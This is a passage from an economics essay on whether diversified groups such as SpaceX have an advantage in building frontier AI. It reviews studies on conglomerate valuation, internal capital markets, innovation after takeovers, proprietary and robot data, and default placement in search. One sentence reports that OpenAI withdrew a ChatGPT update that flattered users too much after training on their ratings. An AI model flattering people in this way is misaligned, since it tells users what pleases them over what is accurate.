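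Traditional conglomerates had separate divisions in unrelated industries and often borrowed to buy them. The firms that Hoberg and Phillips describe use the same research and other assets across related products, usually without adding segments to their accounts. They tend to raise money by selling shares, because research and brands make poor collateral for loans. Their higher valuations therefore support a search company's expansion into maps and office software, but hardly support a rocket company's expansion into chatbots.

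The result may also not apply to AI. Hoberg and Phillips found no significant link between broader scope and capital expenditure, but frontier AI requires a great deal of capital expenditure. A group that expands into frontier AI is therefore doing something rather different from the expansion that investors rewarded.

*Conglomerate Industry Choice and Product Differentiation*, which also used the text of annual reports, found that conglomerates were worth less than matched focused firms when focused firms could easily replicate their products, and worth more when their products were more distinctive and their industries more profitable. This distinction seems more useful here because it is close to the test for a lasting edge. But investors in these studies were pricing profits, and a product can be hard to replicate because of its brand or its customers' habits even when the technology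 behind it is ordinary.

### Valuing divisions one at a time

A firm-wide average can hide a valuable division inside a mediocre group. In *Dissecting Conglomerates*, Boguth, Duchin and Simutin (2016) estimated what investors pay for each kind of division by comparing conglomerates with one another, without using focused firms at this stage.

Suppose one conglomerate has sales of 1 in each of two industries and is worth 5. Another has sales of 2 in the first industry and 1 in the second, and is worth 7. The extra unit of sales in the first industry must be worth 2, which leaves 3 for a unit in the second. With many conglomerates, no single set of values fits every firm exactly, so Boguth and colleagues used a statistical method that finds the best fit for the median firm. They then compared the resulting multiples with those of focused firms.

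Divisions ranged from a 56 percent discount to a 19 percent premium, depending on the industry. The lowest relative values were in energy, high technology and healthcare. Divisions had a 29 percent discount in industries that need little capital and an 11 percent premium in capital-intensive ones. Relative values were also lower in competitive industries and in those with a lot of research and many patents.

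AI needs enormous amounts of capital, which should favour a conglomerate, but it also depends on research and faces strong competition, which should count against one. Boguth and colleagues cite a theory of why competition might matter. A rival will stay out of a market if it expects the company already there to keep investing heavily, but a conglomerate can't promise that convincingly, because headquarters can always move the money elsewhere. A focused developer has fewer places to move it. It is less clear whether the argument applies to a group whose chief executive is determined to win in AI.

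The figures above come from a draft. The abstract of the published version, *Dissecting Conglomerate Valuations* (2022), puts more weight on how the values of a group's divisions move together, and on internal capital markets that can replace expensive outside finance. This somewhat supports the financial case for conglomerates.

### Evidence from other countries

In Germany, the estimated conglomerate discount depends on the method about as much as it does in the United States. Eulerich and Fligge (2024), in *Reevaluating the conglomerate discount in Germany*, studied about 6,000 annual observations from 2000 to 2019. The standard method gave a discount of 11.5 percent. Correcting for the value of debt and the accounting treatment of acquisitions reduced it to between 7.9 and 11.4 percent. Adding large companies from elsewhere in Europe to the comparison group increased the discount by 3.3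 to 4.6 percentage points. The method of Boguth and colleagues produced no discount.

When Eulerich and Fligge also accounted for firms choosing whether to diversify, the discount disappeared in every version of the test. They concluded that diversification did not cause it. Their yearly estimates ranged from a discount of 23.1 percent to a premium of 5.4 percent, so a study covering only a few years could have found a large discount or a small premium, depending on the years.

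*Corporate Diversification and Firm Value*, a survey by Erdorf, Hartmann-Wendels and colleagues (2012), covers a wider range of countries. Diversified firms traded at a discount in Britain and Japan in the 1990s, but Indian business groups traded at a premium. One comparison of national markets found that diversification was relatively more valuable where capital markets were less developed and investors had weaker legal protection. This fits the view that business groups substitute for missing markets. It may help explain why a group like Reliance exists, but the substitute gives it no advantage over foreign developers who have access to those markets.

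### What share prices can show about AI

A group that builds AI could trade at a discount for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its models, such as poor governance, accounting, or disagreement among investors. *Short-Sales Constraints and the Diversification Puzzle* starts from the fact that betting against a share can be difficult, which gives optimists more influence over its price. Suppose one investor values a group's rocket business at 10 and its AI business at 6, and another values them at 6 and 10. As separate companies, each could be sold for 10 to the investor who values it more, for a total of 20. Both investors value the whole group at 16, so it trades at a 20 percent discount without being run any worse. Since opinions about AI companies differ so widely, the effect could be large for a group that owns one.

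A premium is just as ambiguous. Hoberg and Phillips warn that broader firms may gain market power by bundling products or making it harder for competitors to enter. They may also create "kill zones" around a dominant company's business, where start-ups struggle to get funding. A group that bundles its assistant with its office software could become more valuable this way even if its model is no better than anyone else's.

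The standard measure is poorly suited to frontier AI. As Erdorf and colleagues explain, it values each business using a multiple from the narrowest industry with at least five focused firms. Few focused developers of frontier models are publicly traded, so a study might have to use all software companies. Suppose a group has satellite sales of 20 at a multiple of 5, and AI sales of 1 at a software multiple of 6. Its implied value is 106. If investors think the AI business alone is worth 60, the group will trade at about 160 and appear to have a premium of 51 percent. The premium would reflect investors' hopes for AI, which might be just as strong if the AI business were independent.

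The largest digital groups may pose the opposite problem, because AI's effect is hard to detect in a group's total value. If a model developer accounts for 5 percent of a group's value, doubling the developer's value raises the group's by only 5 percent. In the German study, the choice of method alone changed the estimate by more than that.

Valuations can still affect capability by changing the cost of raising money. If the group in the first example had no debt and sold new shares to raise 10 for chips, the new investors would get 20 percent of the company at a value of 40 and about 22 percent at 34.6. This extra cost is fairly small for a group determined to build AI.

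## Studies of investment and research inside diversified firms

Other economists have used the accounts of individual divisions and the patents of individual inventors to study what share prices can't show: whether headquarters gives money to the right divisions, and whether a laboratory does better work inside a group. Most of their data predate large AI models, but they record how managers and researchers behaved when they shared an owner with other businesses.

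### The oil price fall of 1986

Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, found that when oil prices collapsed in 1986, oil companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses by significantly more than the median firm in the same industries. Cheaper oil gave those businesses little reason of their own to invest less, so their investment had probably depended on money from the oil side. The cuts fell mostly on units that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985.

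Schnure (1997), a Federal Reserve economist, soon questioned in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* whether the 26 companies in Lamont's sample had been short of money. Cash flow had risen at six of them, including DuPont, which cut its total investment by $309 million even though its cash flow rose by more than $750 million. Seven others cut investment by far more than their cash flow had fallen, and one invested more than before. That left twelve companies whose behaviour fitted a cash shortage, and most of those showed other signs of having money to spare, such as share buybacks or rising dividends. Together, the 26 companies held $31.5 billion in cash and securities, over a quarter more than a year earlier.

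Schnure thought the companies had fewer projects worth funding. That explains the drop in their total investment, but it explains less well why their businesses outside oil cut back more than their industries did. Perhaps headquarters became cautious about all its businesses at once. An AI laboratory inside a group runs the same risk, since a bad year for satellites or cars could shrink its budget even while its models were improving.

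### Headquarters in normal times and in a crisis

Matvos and Seru (2011), in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, tried to measure the benefits and drawbacks of internal capital markets. In their model, headquarters sets investment for every division but dislikes large differences between the divisions' profits, a preference the theoretical literature calls corporate "socialism." Raising money from outside investors costs extra, by an amount that changes over time. Matvos and Seru estimated how strong each force must have been to produce the decisions that American diversified firms made between 1980 and 2006.

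The average two-division firm invested as though its stronger division were 9 percentage points less productive than it was, and its weaker one 12 points more productive. The distortion was larger in firms whose divisions differed more. If outside money were always easy to raise, these estimates would imply a large advantage for focused firms.

In a crisis, outside money quickly becomes hard to raise. Matvos and Seru tracked this using the gap between the interest rate banks charge one another and the rate on short-term American government debt, which widens when lenders are nervous. When the gap was below 1 percentage point, it hardly affected firms' cost of raising money. At 1.5 points the cost was almost 50 percent higher, and at 2 points it was more than 250 percent higher.

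In the model's simulation of the 2008 crisis, which changed only the cost of outside finance, better allocation inside diversified firms offset 16 to 30 percent of the financial stress, compared with firms that had no internal capital market. Part of the relative gain arose because focused firms could not raise money, while diversified firms could still move it between divisions.

The estimates depend on measuring each division's productivity correctly, which is difficult with company accounts. Matvos and Seru (2013) reported similar results with other measures of productivity, and when they used only differences between divisions caused by changes in the oil price.

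The 1997 crisis in South Korea was a harsher test. The interest rate on three-year bonds of well-rated companies jumped from 14.1 to 24.3 percent in December, and the number of bond issues fell by more than half the following year. *Internal Capital Markets in Business Groups* (Almeida and Kim, 2012) compares member firms of the chaebol with independent firms that had looked similar before the crisis. Investment fell from 10.4 to 7.2 percent of assets at the chaebol firms and from 10.8 to 2.1 percent at the independent firms.

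The two kinds of firm had invested at similar rates in normal years and in the 1992 recession, when demand fell but finance remained available, so the groups' advantage seems to have come from funding. Almeida and Kim found no significant difference in how much outside money the two kinds of firm raised, which counts against the explanation that political connections gave the chaebol easier access to banks. The more diversified groups also cut investment less than the narrower ones. Daewoo, the fourth-largest group, still went bankrupt.

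The published version of *Internal Capital Markets in Business Groups* (2015) reports that the groups moved cash from slow-growing members to fast-growing ones by having one member firm buy shares in another. This looks like the winner-picking that Stein described. But *The Very Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, which covers Korean groups from 1991 to 2000, found that before the crisis, weak firms with few opportunities had invested more than strong firms with good ones. Headquarters may choose more carefully once money is scarce.

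Almeida and Kim also cite Kuppuswamy and Villalonga, who found that internal capital markets helped American conglomerates through the crisis of 2008 and 2009. Together with the Korean results, this makes the value of internal funding in a credit crunch one of the better-supported findings about diversified firms.

### Improving a group without breaking it up

If headquarters allocates money badly, the group could be broken up or headquarters could be made to do better. Kim (2020), in *Disappearing Discounts*, studied 148 campaigns between 1994 and 2014 in which activist hedge funds bought stakes in 137 conglomerates and pressed their managers for changes. Afterwards the firms invested more in divisions with good prospects, and those divisions depended less on their own cash. The diversification discount disappeared at the targeted firms, while it kept growing at similar conglomerates that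 no fund had targeted.

Firms that kept their range of businesses improved at least as much as firms that sold some. The gains were larger where an outsider replaced the chief executive, which suggests that ties between headquarters and division managers had been part of the problem. Kim also noted that, by one recent method of measurement, there was almost no discount before the campaigns began. On that reading, the groups had always had a useful internal capital market but had not been using it properly.

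Activists pick companies they think they can improve, so the study can't show what outside pressure would do to an average group. Kim found no sign that the targets would have recovered on their own. But the targets averaged $2.3 billion in assets, which is small for a company that trains frontier models. Activists also need votes, and Musk's voting majority at SpaceX leaves outside shareholders little power to change how the company divides money between rockets, satellites and AI.

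Lovallo, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Resource re-allocation capabilities in internal capital markets*, found that performance was highest among firms that shifted a moderate amount of money between their divisions, and lower among those that shifted very little or a great deal. This is a correlation, and poor performance may well lead a company to move money in a hurry.

### Research after a takeover

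An owner affects a laboratory in other ways besides funding it. Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, examined whether joining a conglomerate changes a firm's research. Conglomerates with more active internal capital markets produced less novel research on average, but this could have been because of the kind of firm they tended to buy. They might have preferred companies that had already developed their one big idea.

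To separate the effect of ownership from the choice of target, Seru compared companies whose friendly takeovers went through with companies whose friendly takeovers collapsed for reasons unrelated to research. He read news reports on each failed deal to find suitable cases, such as mergers that fell apart around the stock-market crash of 1987. If chance decided which deals survived, the companies in the failed deals show what would have happened to the acquired companies without a takeover.

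He measured novelty by the average number of citations a company's patents received from later patents, and compared how that average changed at acquired firms and at firms whose deals failed. For example, if the average fell from 10 to 4 at acquired firms and from 10 to 9 at firms in failed deals, the estimated effect of the takeover would be a loss of 5 citations per patent.

In Seru's data, the novelty of research at companies bought by a firm in a different line of business fell by about 60 percent relative to companies whose deals had failed. Companies bought by a firm in their own line of business showed no such decline, so the ordinary disruption of a merger can't easily explain it. The decline was larger when the buyer was already diversified and regularly moved money between its divisions.

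Many inventors left, but at about the same rate in both groups, so the loss of the best inventors is probably not the main explanation. The larger change was among those who stayed, and the impact of an average inventor's work fell by more than half.

Seru's proposed explanation is that researchers know far more about a novel project's chances than headquarters does. When divisions compete for the same money, researchers have reason to present their work favorably. Headquarters knows this and becomes reluctant to fund projects it can't evaluate, so inventors have less reason to propose them. On this account, moving money between divisions is the main advantage of an internal capital market, but it also discourages novel research.

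Diversified buyers may have moved some novel research outside the firm instead of stopping it. They formed more alliances and joint ventures after the merger, and about 40 percent of the decline in novel research occurred in cases where they did so. Seru found no difference in market value or accounting performance between the two groups, which fits this explanation. In *Firm Boundaries Matter* he also found that conglomerates with more novel research tended to let their divisions control their own research budgets.

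The study is a limited guide to AI. Patents miss much of what an AI laboratory learns, because developers publish some of it and keep the rest secret. Seru also studied companies that conglomerates bought, so his results are weak evidence about a laboratory that grew up inside one. SpaceX's purchase of xAI is closer to his cases, although Musk already controlled both companies and presumably knew more about xAI than most buyers know about a target.

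### What the buyer gains

Koh, Wang and You (2020), in *The Bright Side of Diversification*, repeated Seru's design, which measured research at acquired companies, and added the buyers. Like Seru, they found that the acquired companies did worse, by about four patents a year compared with companies whose deals had collapsed. The buyers gained nearly 18 patents a year over buyers whose deals had collapsed, and most of the gain remained when Koh and colleagues excluded patents from the newly acquired divisions.

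Both studies find that targets decline after a takeover, but they differ on what that implies. Koh and colleagues blame disruption, since staff worry about their jobs while the new owner reorganises. That explanation fits poorly with Seru's finding that takeovers within one industry did no such damage. Koh and colleagues' stronger point is that knowledge can flow to the buyer, which a study of targets alone would miss.

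The patent counts can't show whether the combined firm's research became more novel. In a separate estimate, successful buyers gained about 15 patents and 37 citations a year, or roughly two and a half citations for each extra patent. A firm can raise its total citations by adding many such patents, even as its average patent becomes less important.

Koh and colleagues also compared diversified and focused firms in an analysis that did not rely on mergers, using 14,841 annual observations from 1984 to 2007. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of research spending was associated with a 143 percent increase in patents among diversified firms and a 71 percent increase among focused ones. The return on research spending was higher in diversified firms whose businesses used similar technologies, and in those where a senior executive coordinated research across divisions.

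They give Amazon as an example. The company started work on its Fire phone and its Echo speaker at about the same time. Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told shareholders that it had moved the lessons and the developers from the phone to the speaker and its assistant, Alexa. Alexa also ran on Amazon's own cloud. These technologies are closely related, and a company with only those businesses could have done the same.

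Part of what an acquired firm loses may be the usefulness of its research to other firms. *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries*, by Bena, Erel and colleagues, analysed the text of patents by the same lead inventors before and after mergers. After a completed merger, the inventors' patents became 29 to 47 percent more specific to the work of the buyer's inventors. A patent tailored to one owner probably attracts fewer citations from others, so the same change could appear as a loss in Seru's data and still benefit the buyer. Such tailoring might be the purpose of the purchase for a group that wants its AI to design better satellites, but it does less for a model that has to compete on general ability.

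The gains may also come from the combined firm's size. In the Great Merger Wave around 1900, many American manufacturers combined into a few large companies. The economist Creanza found that patenting at the merged firms rose about fourfold, and breakthroughs about sixfold, compared with firms in the same area of technology that did not merge. But most of those mergers joined competitors, so they increased size and market power much more than breadth.

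### Basic research and the central laboratory

Akcigit and colleagues found that French companies active in more industries invested more in basic research, as Nelson had predicted. This supports the idea that breadth affects which kinds of research a company funds, but it doesn't show that diversified companies use the results better than others would. The link may also run the other way, with a laboratory's discoveries leading a company into new industries. Akcigit and colleagues also warned that subsidising all research at one rate can worsen the shortage of basic research, because too much of the money goes to applied work.

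The range of technologies that a firm explores may matter more than the range of industries it sells in. *Technology Conglomeration, Strategic Alliances, and Corporate Innovation* found that firms working in several active fields of invention at once produced more novel or influential patents. These firms were also more likely to form alliances, after which knowledge passed between the partners. A focused AI developer could also have this kind of breadth, since it doesn't require owning a factory in every field.

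*The Organization of R&D in American Corporations* compares firms that have a central laboratory with firms that leave research to their divisions. Central research was more scientific and broader, and had more technical impact, but it was more common in firms with a narrow range of businesses. Firms with decentralised research spent less on it and got fewer patents per dollar, yet had faster sales growth and higher market values.

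This result and Seru's apparently conflicting finding, that the more inventive conglomerates had decentralised budgets, can both hold if a central laboratory works well only where headquarters understands the business. A narrow firm can run one laboratory for the whole company, but in a group that makes both rockets and chatbots, the people who can judge a research proposal are mostly in the divisions.

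Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, is the usual example of a great corporate laboratory. AT&T's network needed vast numbers of amplifiers and switches. Vacuum tubes used a lot of power and burned out, and mechanical relays were slow, so AT&T had good reason to pay for research on a solid-state replacement. In 1947 Bell researchers built the transistor. AT&T had given them a hard problem, a long-term budget and a certain first customer. Supporters of industrial conglomerates expect something close to this from a captive problem stream.

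But AT&T was a regulated telephone monopoly with its own equipment factories, all serving one industry, so Bell Laboratories is an example of research in a vertically integrated company more than in a diversified one. Its lead in transistors also didn't stay inside the company. AT&T began licensing the technology to other manufacturers in 1952, and an antitrust settlement in 1956 required it to license its existing patents, mostly without charge. Other companies, including some with no telephone business, built much of the semiconductor industry.

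In the following decades, many large American companies moved away from scientific research towards development and relied more on outside knowledge. Frontier AI partly reverses that shift, since companies again pay for research on a very large scale. Focused developers do so too, contrary to what one would expect from Nelson's argument.

### Which research and which financing conditions suit a group

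Seru's explanation depends on how hard it is for headquarters to judge a project, and AI research varies widely in this respect. Training a larger model by a proven method is expensive, but test scores soon show whether it worked, and headquarters can compare them with competitors' scores. An unproven training method is more like the novel projects in Seru's study. It may look like a failure for a year, and only the researchers can tell whether it deserves another. A diversified group should therefore do relatively better at scaling up known methods, if it has the money, and relatively worse at unusual ideas that must compete for funding every year with projects such as a new factory.

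A group can protect such ideas by giving its laboratory a budget that other divisions can't draw on. This removes some of the discouragement, but the group also loses some of the freedom to move money between divisions that made its internal capital market valuable. It then treats the laboratory much as an outside investor treats a focused developer.

Sharing knowledge between businesses is more promising where they use related technologies. *Rise of the New Conglomerates* describes how companies such as Alphabet, Amazon, Alibaba and Samsung use shared customer data, common algorithms and AI to coordinate varied businesses. The study identified 24 such firms from their industry codes and share of internet revenue, and drew on interviews and case studies of some of them. It doesn't compare their technology with that of focused rivals, so it is better evidence of how diversification might help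 than of whether it does.

The study also suggests that the older businesses are not the only source of money for the new ones. It reports that investors hoping for speculative gains subsidised much of these firms' expansion, and that the firms had to cut back when demand fell after the pandemic. Companies that focus on AI can also raise money from such investors, as long as those investors remain willing.

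If investors stopped funding AI, a group with steady profits from other businesses could keep training models while focused developers cut back, though perhaps not for long. In Matvos and Seru's simulation, diversified firms gained value relative to focused ones as credit tightened in 2008, and the pattern reversed as markets recovered in 2009 and 2010. Korean group firms, however, remained more profitable than comparable independents for up to three years after the 1997 crisis. Several generations of AI models come out in three years, and a developer that lacked the money to train even one of them could struggle to catch up.

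## Experiments on proprietary data and default placement

A group's other businesses could also help its AI division by supplying data and putting its assistant in front of their customers. Researchers have tested parts of both claims, but mostly on small models, robots and search engines. Training a frontier model twice, with and without one company's data, would show directly what the data add, but very few organisations could afford it.

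### More data and more kinds of data

Carballa-Smichowski, Duch-Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Economies of scope in data aggregation*, compare a dataset to a spreadsheet in which each row is an observation, such as a patient, and each column is a variable, such as age or blood pressure. Adding rows increases the data's scale, and adding columns increases its scope. A hospital gains scale when it doubles its number of patients and scope when it links their records to their jobs and incomes. Any company that grows can collect more rows, so a conglomerate's breadth matters mainly if it adds useful columns.

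They write f(x) for the accuracy of the predictions that a model can make from dataset x. Merging two datasets produces economies of scope if

f(x₁ + x₂) > max{f(x₁), f(x₂)}

so the merged data must predict better than either set alone. Panzar and Willig's condition, by contrast, is about costs and not about accuracy.

To test the idea, the researchers, some of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, linked a Dutch survey panel to the national register of prescribed medicines. The panel's roughly 7,500 members answer monthly questions about subjects such as health, work and income. The cleaned dataset had 22,792 rows and 807 columns. The researchers trained models to predict people's survey answers about how healthy they felt and how much health problems had hindered their activities. Each series of models started with a small random selection of columns and gained another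 5 percent of the columns at each step, while the number of rows stayed the same.

A 1 percent increase in the number of columns raised the accuracy score by 0.087 to 0.132 percent. At that rate, doubling the columns would raise a model's score from 48 out of 100, the study's average, to between 51 and 53. Columns that overlapped less with one another helped more. The estimated gain was 0.114 percent when the researchers dropped one of every pair of columns with a correlation above 0.5, and 0.069 percent when they dropped only those above 0.9. They also report increasing returns until a model had about 69 percent of the columns, and diminishing returns after that. But the differences are smaller than the margins of error, so the shape of the curve is uncertain.

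The result holds for two subjective survey answers. When the researchers tried to predict medical facts such as chronic lung disease, the estimates were too erratic to use. The design also depends on knowing several things about the same people, and 92 percent of the panel appeared in the medicine register. A digital group can often link its data this way because the same person searches, shops and watches videos. Records of shipyard welds and chatbot conversations can't be linked this way because they don't describe the same people.

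Even closely related businesses may gain little from pooling their data. Bajari and colleagues, cited by Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues, found that pooling the histories of several product markets did not make Amazon's sales forecasts more accurate. The Dutch study also shows that data can be pooled without a common owner, since the survey and the register came from separate organisations.

### A financial company's own model

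A language model learns from documents, so it doesn't need matching rows. In 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, tested whether a company's private archive makes such a model better. It trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text. BloombergGPT beat the open models that Bloomberg compared it with on most financial tasks.

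Within months, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model built without Bloomberg's private archive. GPT-4 did better at judging the sentiment of financial news and at answering questions that required arithmetic on company reports. BloombergGPT remained better at identifying the names of people and organisations.

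This comparison is weak evidence that private data are worthless. OpenAI almost certainly used far more compute, and a fair test would change only the data. Bloomberg's widest leads over the open models also came on its internal tests, which outsiders couldn't run on GPT-4. But the comparison shows how quickly a better general model can overtake a specialised one. A company can also benefit from its data without training a model, because it can keep its archive private and give a general model the relevant documents with each question.

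### Pooling data across robots

Physical data are the strongest candidate for an asset that an AI developer can't copy from the web. Google needed 17 months and 13 robots to record about 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1, an early general-purpose robot model, according to the survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (He and Xu, 2026). A conglomerate that already runs factories might collect such data as a by-product.

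The best-known early test of pooling robot data was Open X-Embodiment. In 2023, researchers from 21 institutions combined about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. They trained one model on the pooled data and compared it with each laboratory's own method for its robot. In laboratories with little data, the pooled model succeeded about 50 percent more often on average, so here too separate owners benefited by sharing. For robots that already had a lot of data, it did no better than the same model trained on that robot's data alone, and only a larger model gained from pooling.

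A model trained on pooled data may also do worse than one trained only on data from the robot in question, which researchers call negative transfer. According to He and Xu, the proportions of the mixture can change a robot's success rate substantially, and a model may learn to recognise which dataset an image came from instead of learning the task. They graded the main claim in each of 185 papers. In 145, the researchers had isolated the effect of the reused data or model, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication of any of them.

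More recent experiments measure how much robots improve as the hours of training data grow. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports steady improvement on 25 tasks and on each of three robots as the data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and instructions into movements.) *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) used data from six cross-robot datasets and found that performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the hours between 200 and 3,000, so each doubling of the data added about the same amount.

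*UniWAM* (2026) provides a basis for roughly estimating what a group's own factory data might add. Average task completion rose from 0.35 with 250 hours of robot data to 0.67 with 5,000 hours, or about 7 percentage points per doubling of the data. If the same rate held at larger scales, adding 10,000 factory hours to a pool of 100,000 would raise completion by only about 1 point. The gain could be larger if the new hours covered something missing from the pool, but for ordinary movements even a substantial private supply may make little difference.

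Video of people may substitute for some robot data. In the *UniWAM* experiments, adding such video began to help once the researchers had about 1,000 hours of robot data. For *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), another team trained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands, and again found that robots' success rose with the logarithm of the hours. The team released all 50,000 hours, with annotations of hand movements, so rivals can use them too.

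Focused companies are also collecting physical data themselves. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the robotics start-up Generalist AI reported gathering 270,000 hours of data from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. It had half a million hours by the time of *GEN-1*. The Chinese group Xiaomi, which makes phones, appliances and cars, reported more than 100,000 hours in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). But Xiaomi used hand-held grippers that record a person's movements, and a company without factories could hire people to use the same devices.

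These collections leave less room for an industrial group's advantage than the slow start with RT-1 suggested. Some data will remain scarce, however. He and Xu point out that ordinary video of people contains no measurements of contact, and *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that broad data help robots cope with new situations but leave their physical skills limited in precision. A turbine factory with decades of measurements at very fine tolerances may therefore have data that ordinary video cannot supply. How much those data would help is unclear, since *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes that researchers still don't have a clear understanding of which difficulties more data can remove and which need engineering work on each robot.

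All these experiments measure how well robots handle physical tasks. None tests whether the same data would make a general model better at science, programming or conversation, so they can't show that a group with many factories would have a better frontier model.

### Why feedback may be worth more than records

A company's archive mostly records what people did, while feedback from use shows whether the model's own attempt worked. An archive of finished bridge designs contains few of the mistakes a model would make, so a model can imitate the designs without learning which of its own would collapse. If engineers test one of the model's designs and it fails, the developer learns of an error to correct. Feedback also keeps arriving, and it stays useful as the model improves because people bring harder problems to a better tool.

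Some kinds of feedback are more reliable than others. A programmer may accept a suggested edit without noticing a bug, while a failed automated test usually indicates a real problem. Graded outcomes, such as whether a repaired machine was still working a year later, are even more reliable but take much longer to obtain. An industrial group could collect all three from its own engineers.

Developers have tried training on users' reactions, with mixed results. The coding-tool company Cursor reported in 2025 that training its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accepted cut the number of suggestions by 21 percent and raised the acceptance rate by 28 percent. The same year, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used in training ChatGPT. These ratings rewarded answers people liked, which were not always the best ones. OpenAI withdrew the resulting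 update because it flattered people too much, and concluded that the ratings had probably contributed.

Web search offers a better measure of what feedback is worth at scale, because search engines have learned from clicks for decades. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues used internal logs from Microsoft's search engine Bing to study queries that were new to it. As Bing collected more data on these queries, the click rate on their results rose with the logarithm of the number of searches. The researchers estimate that the rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent if Bing had Google's far larger store of data, but they call this speculative because it rests on strong assumptions.

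Feedback seems to matter more for rare problems. In a study reviewed by Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues, Klein and colleagues found that a small search engine could match Google on popular queries but not on infrequent ones. This finding is more encouraging for industrial groups, whose engineers deal with problems few other people have. But a general model must also do well on common problems, where a rival with a moderate number of users can learn most of the same lessons.

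Clicks are also much weaker feedback than a failed engineering test, so the findings on search may understate how much AI could learn from a factory. Robotics research hasn't settled the question. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling studies mostly cover learning before deployment and don't directly describe a robot that keeps learning from its own work. A steady supply of problems from a conglomerate's own businesses is therefore a plausible source of advantage, but experiments have barely tested it.

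### What defaults did in web search

Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment to find out how much Google's share of web search depends on being the default, the search engine people get if they choose nothing. They recruited 2,354 people who searched on desktop computers and asked them to install a browser extension that recorded their searches. Before the experiment, 96 percent of them used Google for most of their searches.

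Participants were randomly assigned to a control group, which changed nothing, or to one of three other groups. Those three groups, and the results for their Google users, were as follows.

| Treatment | What the researchers did | Result among Google users |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people to pick a default search engine | 1.2 percent switched to Bing |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 81 percent accepted, and 46 percent of those still used Bing after two months |
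| Switch bonus | Offered money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | With $10, 58 percent switched, and 33 percent of those chose to stay |

About 37 percent of the default-change group were still using Bing two months later, compared with the 1.2 percent who switched when the researchers simply asked. Some had come to like it, but 42 percent of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered. The effect of experience is clearer in the switch-bonus group, because everyone in it had to make a choice at the end. Most of those who chose to stay with Bing said it was better than they had expected.

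Habit and inexperience explained only part of Google's lead. In the researchers' model, removing every obstacle to switching, including mistaken beliefs about quality, raises Bing's share of the two-company market from 11 to 24 percent. Google would keep the rest because many people prefer it.

The researchers also made Bing worse for some people by reversing the order of its results. These users noticed and rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the data are compatible with one as large as 9 points. In search, at least, a group could therefore probably keep many users of a somewhat inferior product by making it the default, but the estimate from Bing's logs suggests that the extra use would improve the product only slightly.

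The experiment covered desktop computers only, and its paid survey-takers were more educated than Americans in general. It also tested a single product, so it can't show whether a group that earns more from its defaults spends the money on better research. Companies can also buy default placement in channels they don't own. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default in browsers and on Android devices, so an AI developer without a browser could in principle buy placement too.

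### A test of AI inside a search engine

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a comparable experiment on AI built into a product people already use. Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned 1,065 Americans who used Google and its Chrome browser to one of three versions of Google Search for two weeks. One group saw the normal page, a second saw it without the summaries, and a third went to AI Mode, a conversational version of the search engine, for every query.

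Summaries would normally have appeared for about 42 percent of the searches. In those searches, people who saw them clicked on 0.38 outside links per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't, so the summaries reduced clicks by about 38 percent. Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page. Removing them did not change how often people searched or how satisfied they were, and over 95 percent noticed nothing or were unsure. Google's position thus got people to rely on its AI without measurably increasing their satisfaction.

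People resisted AI Mode, which was a larger change. Many more people in that group left the study, and some installed other extensions to get around it. Because so many dropped out, Agarwal and Sen treat that group's results as exploratory. The experiment also didn't offer anyone a rival assistant, so it shows how people respond to AI that a company places in front of them, but not whether this draws them away from ChatGPT or Claude.

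### Assistants people meet and assistants they look for

Current usage figures allow a rough comparison between assistants with a large captive channel and those without one. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) gave the share of American adults who ever used each assistant.

| Assistant | Products of the same owner that carry it | Adults who ever use it |
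|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | None of comparable size | 44 percent |
| Gemini (Google) | Search, Android, Chrome, office software | 24 percent |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Windows, office software | 17 percent |
| Meta AI | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | 14 percent |
| Grok (SpaceX) | X | 8 percent |
| Claude (Anthropic) | None of comparable size | 6 percent |

ChatGPT, the leader, had no established product to distribute it, but it started early. Google's existing products seem to have helped Gemini catch up. The Gemini app passed one billion monthly users by 11 August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026). ChatGPT had passed that mark about ten weeks earlier and had a billion weekly users in July, as 林 (2026) reports in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*. Weekly use is a stricter measure, because someone who opens an app once in a month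 counts as a monthly user.

The same report gives October's shares of visits to AI websites, as measured by the analytics company Similarweb. ChatGPT had 55.7 percent, Gemini 24.2 percent and Claude 11.5 percent. Gemini's share had almost doubled in a year but was down from about 27.8 percent in May. Claude's had risen from 2.3 percent. These figures understate Google's reach because they leave out mobile apps, much of the use that comes through Android phones, and AI Mode, which has more than a billion monthly users.

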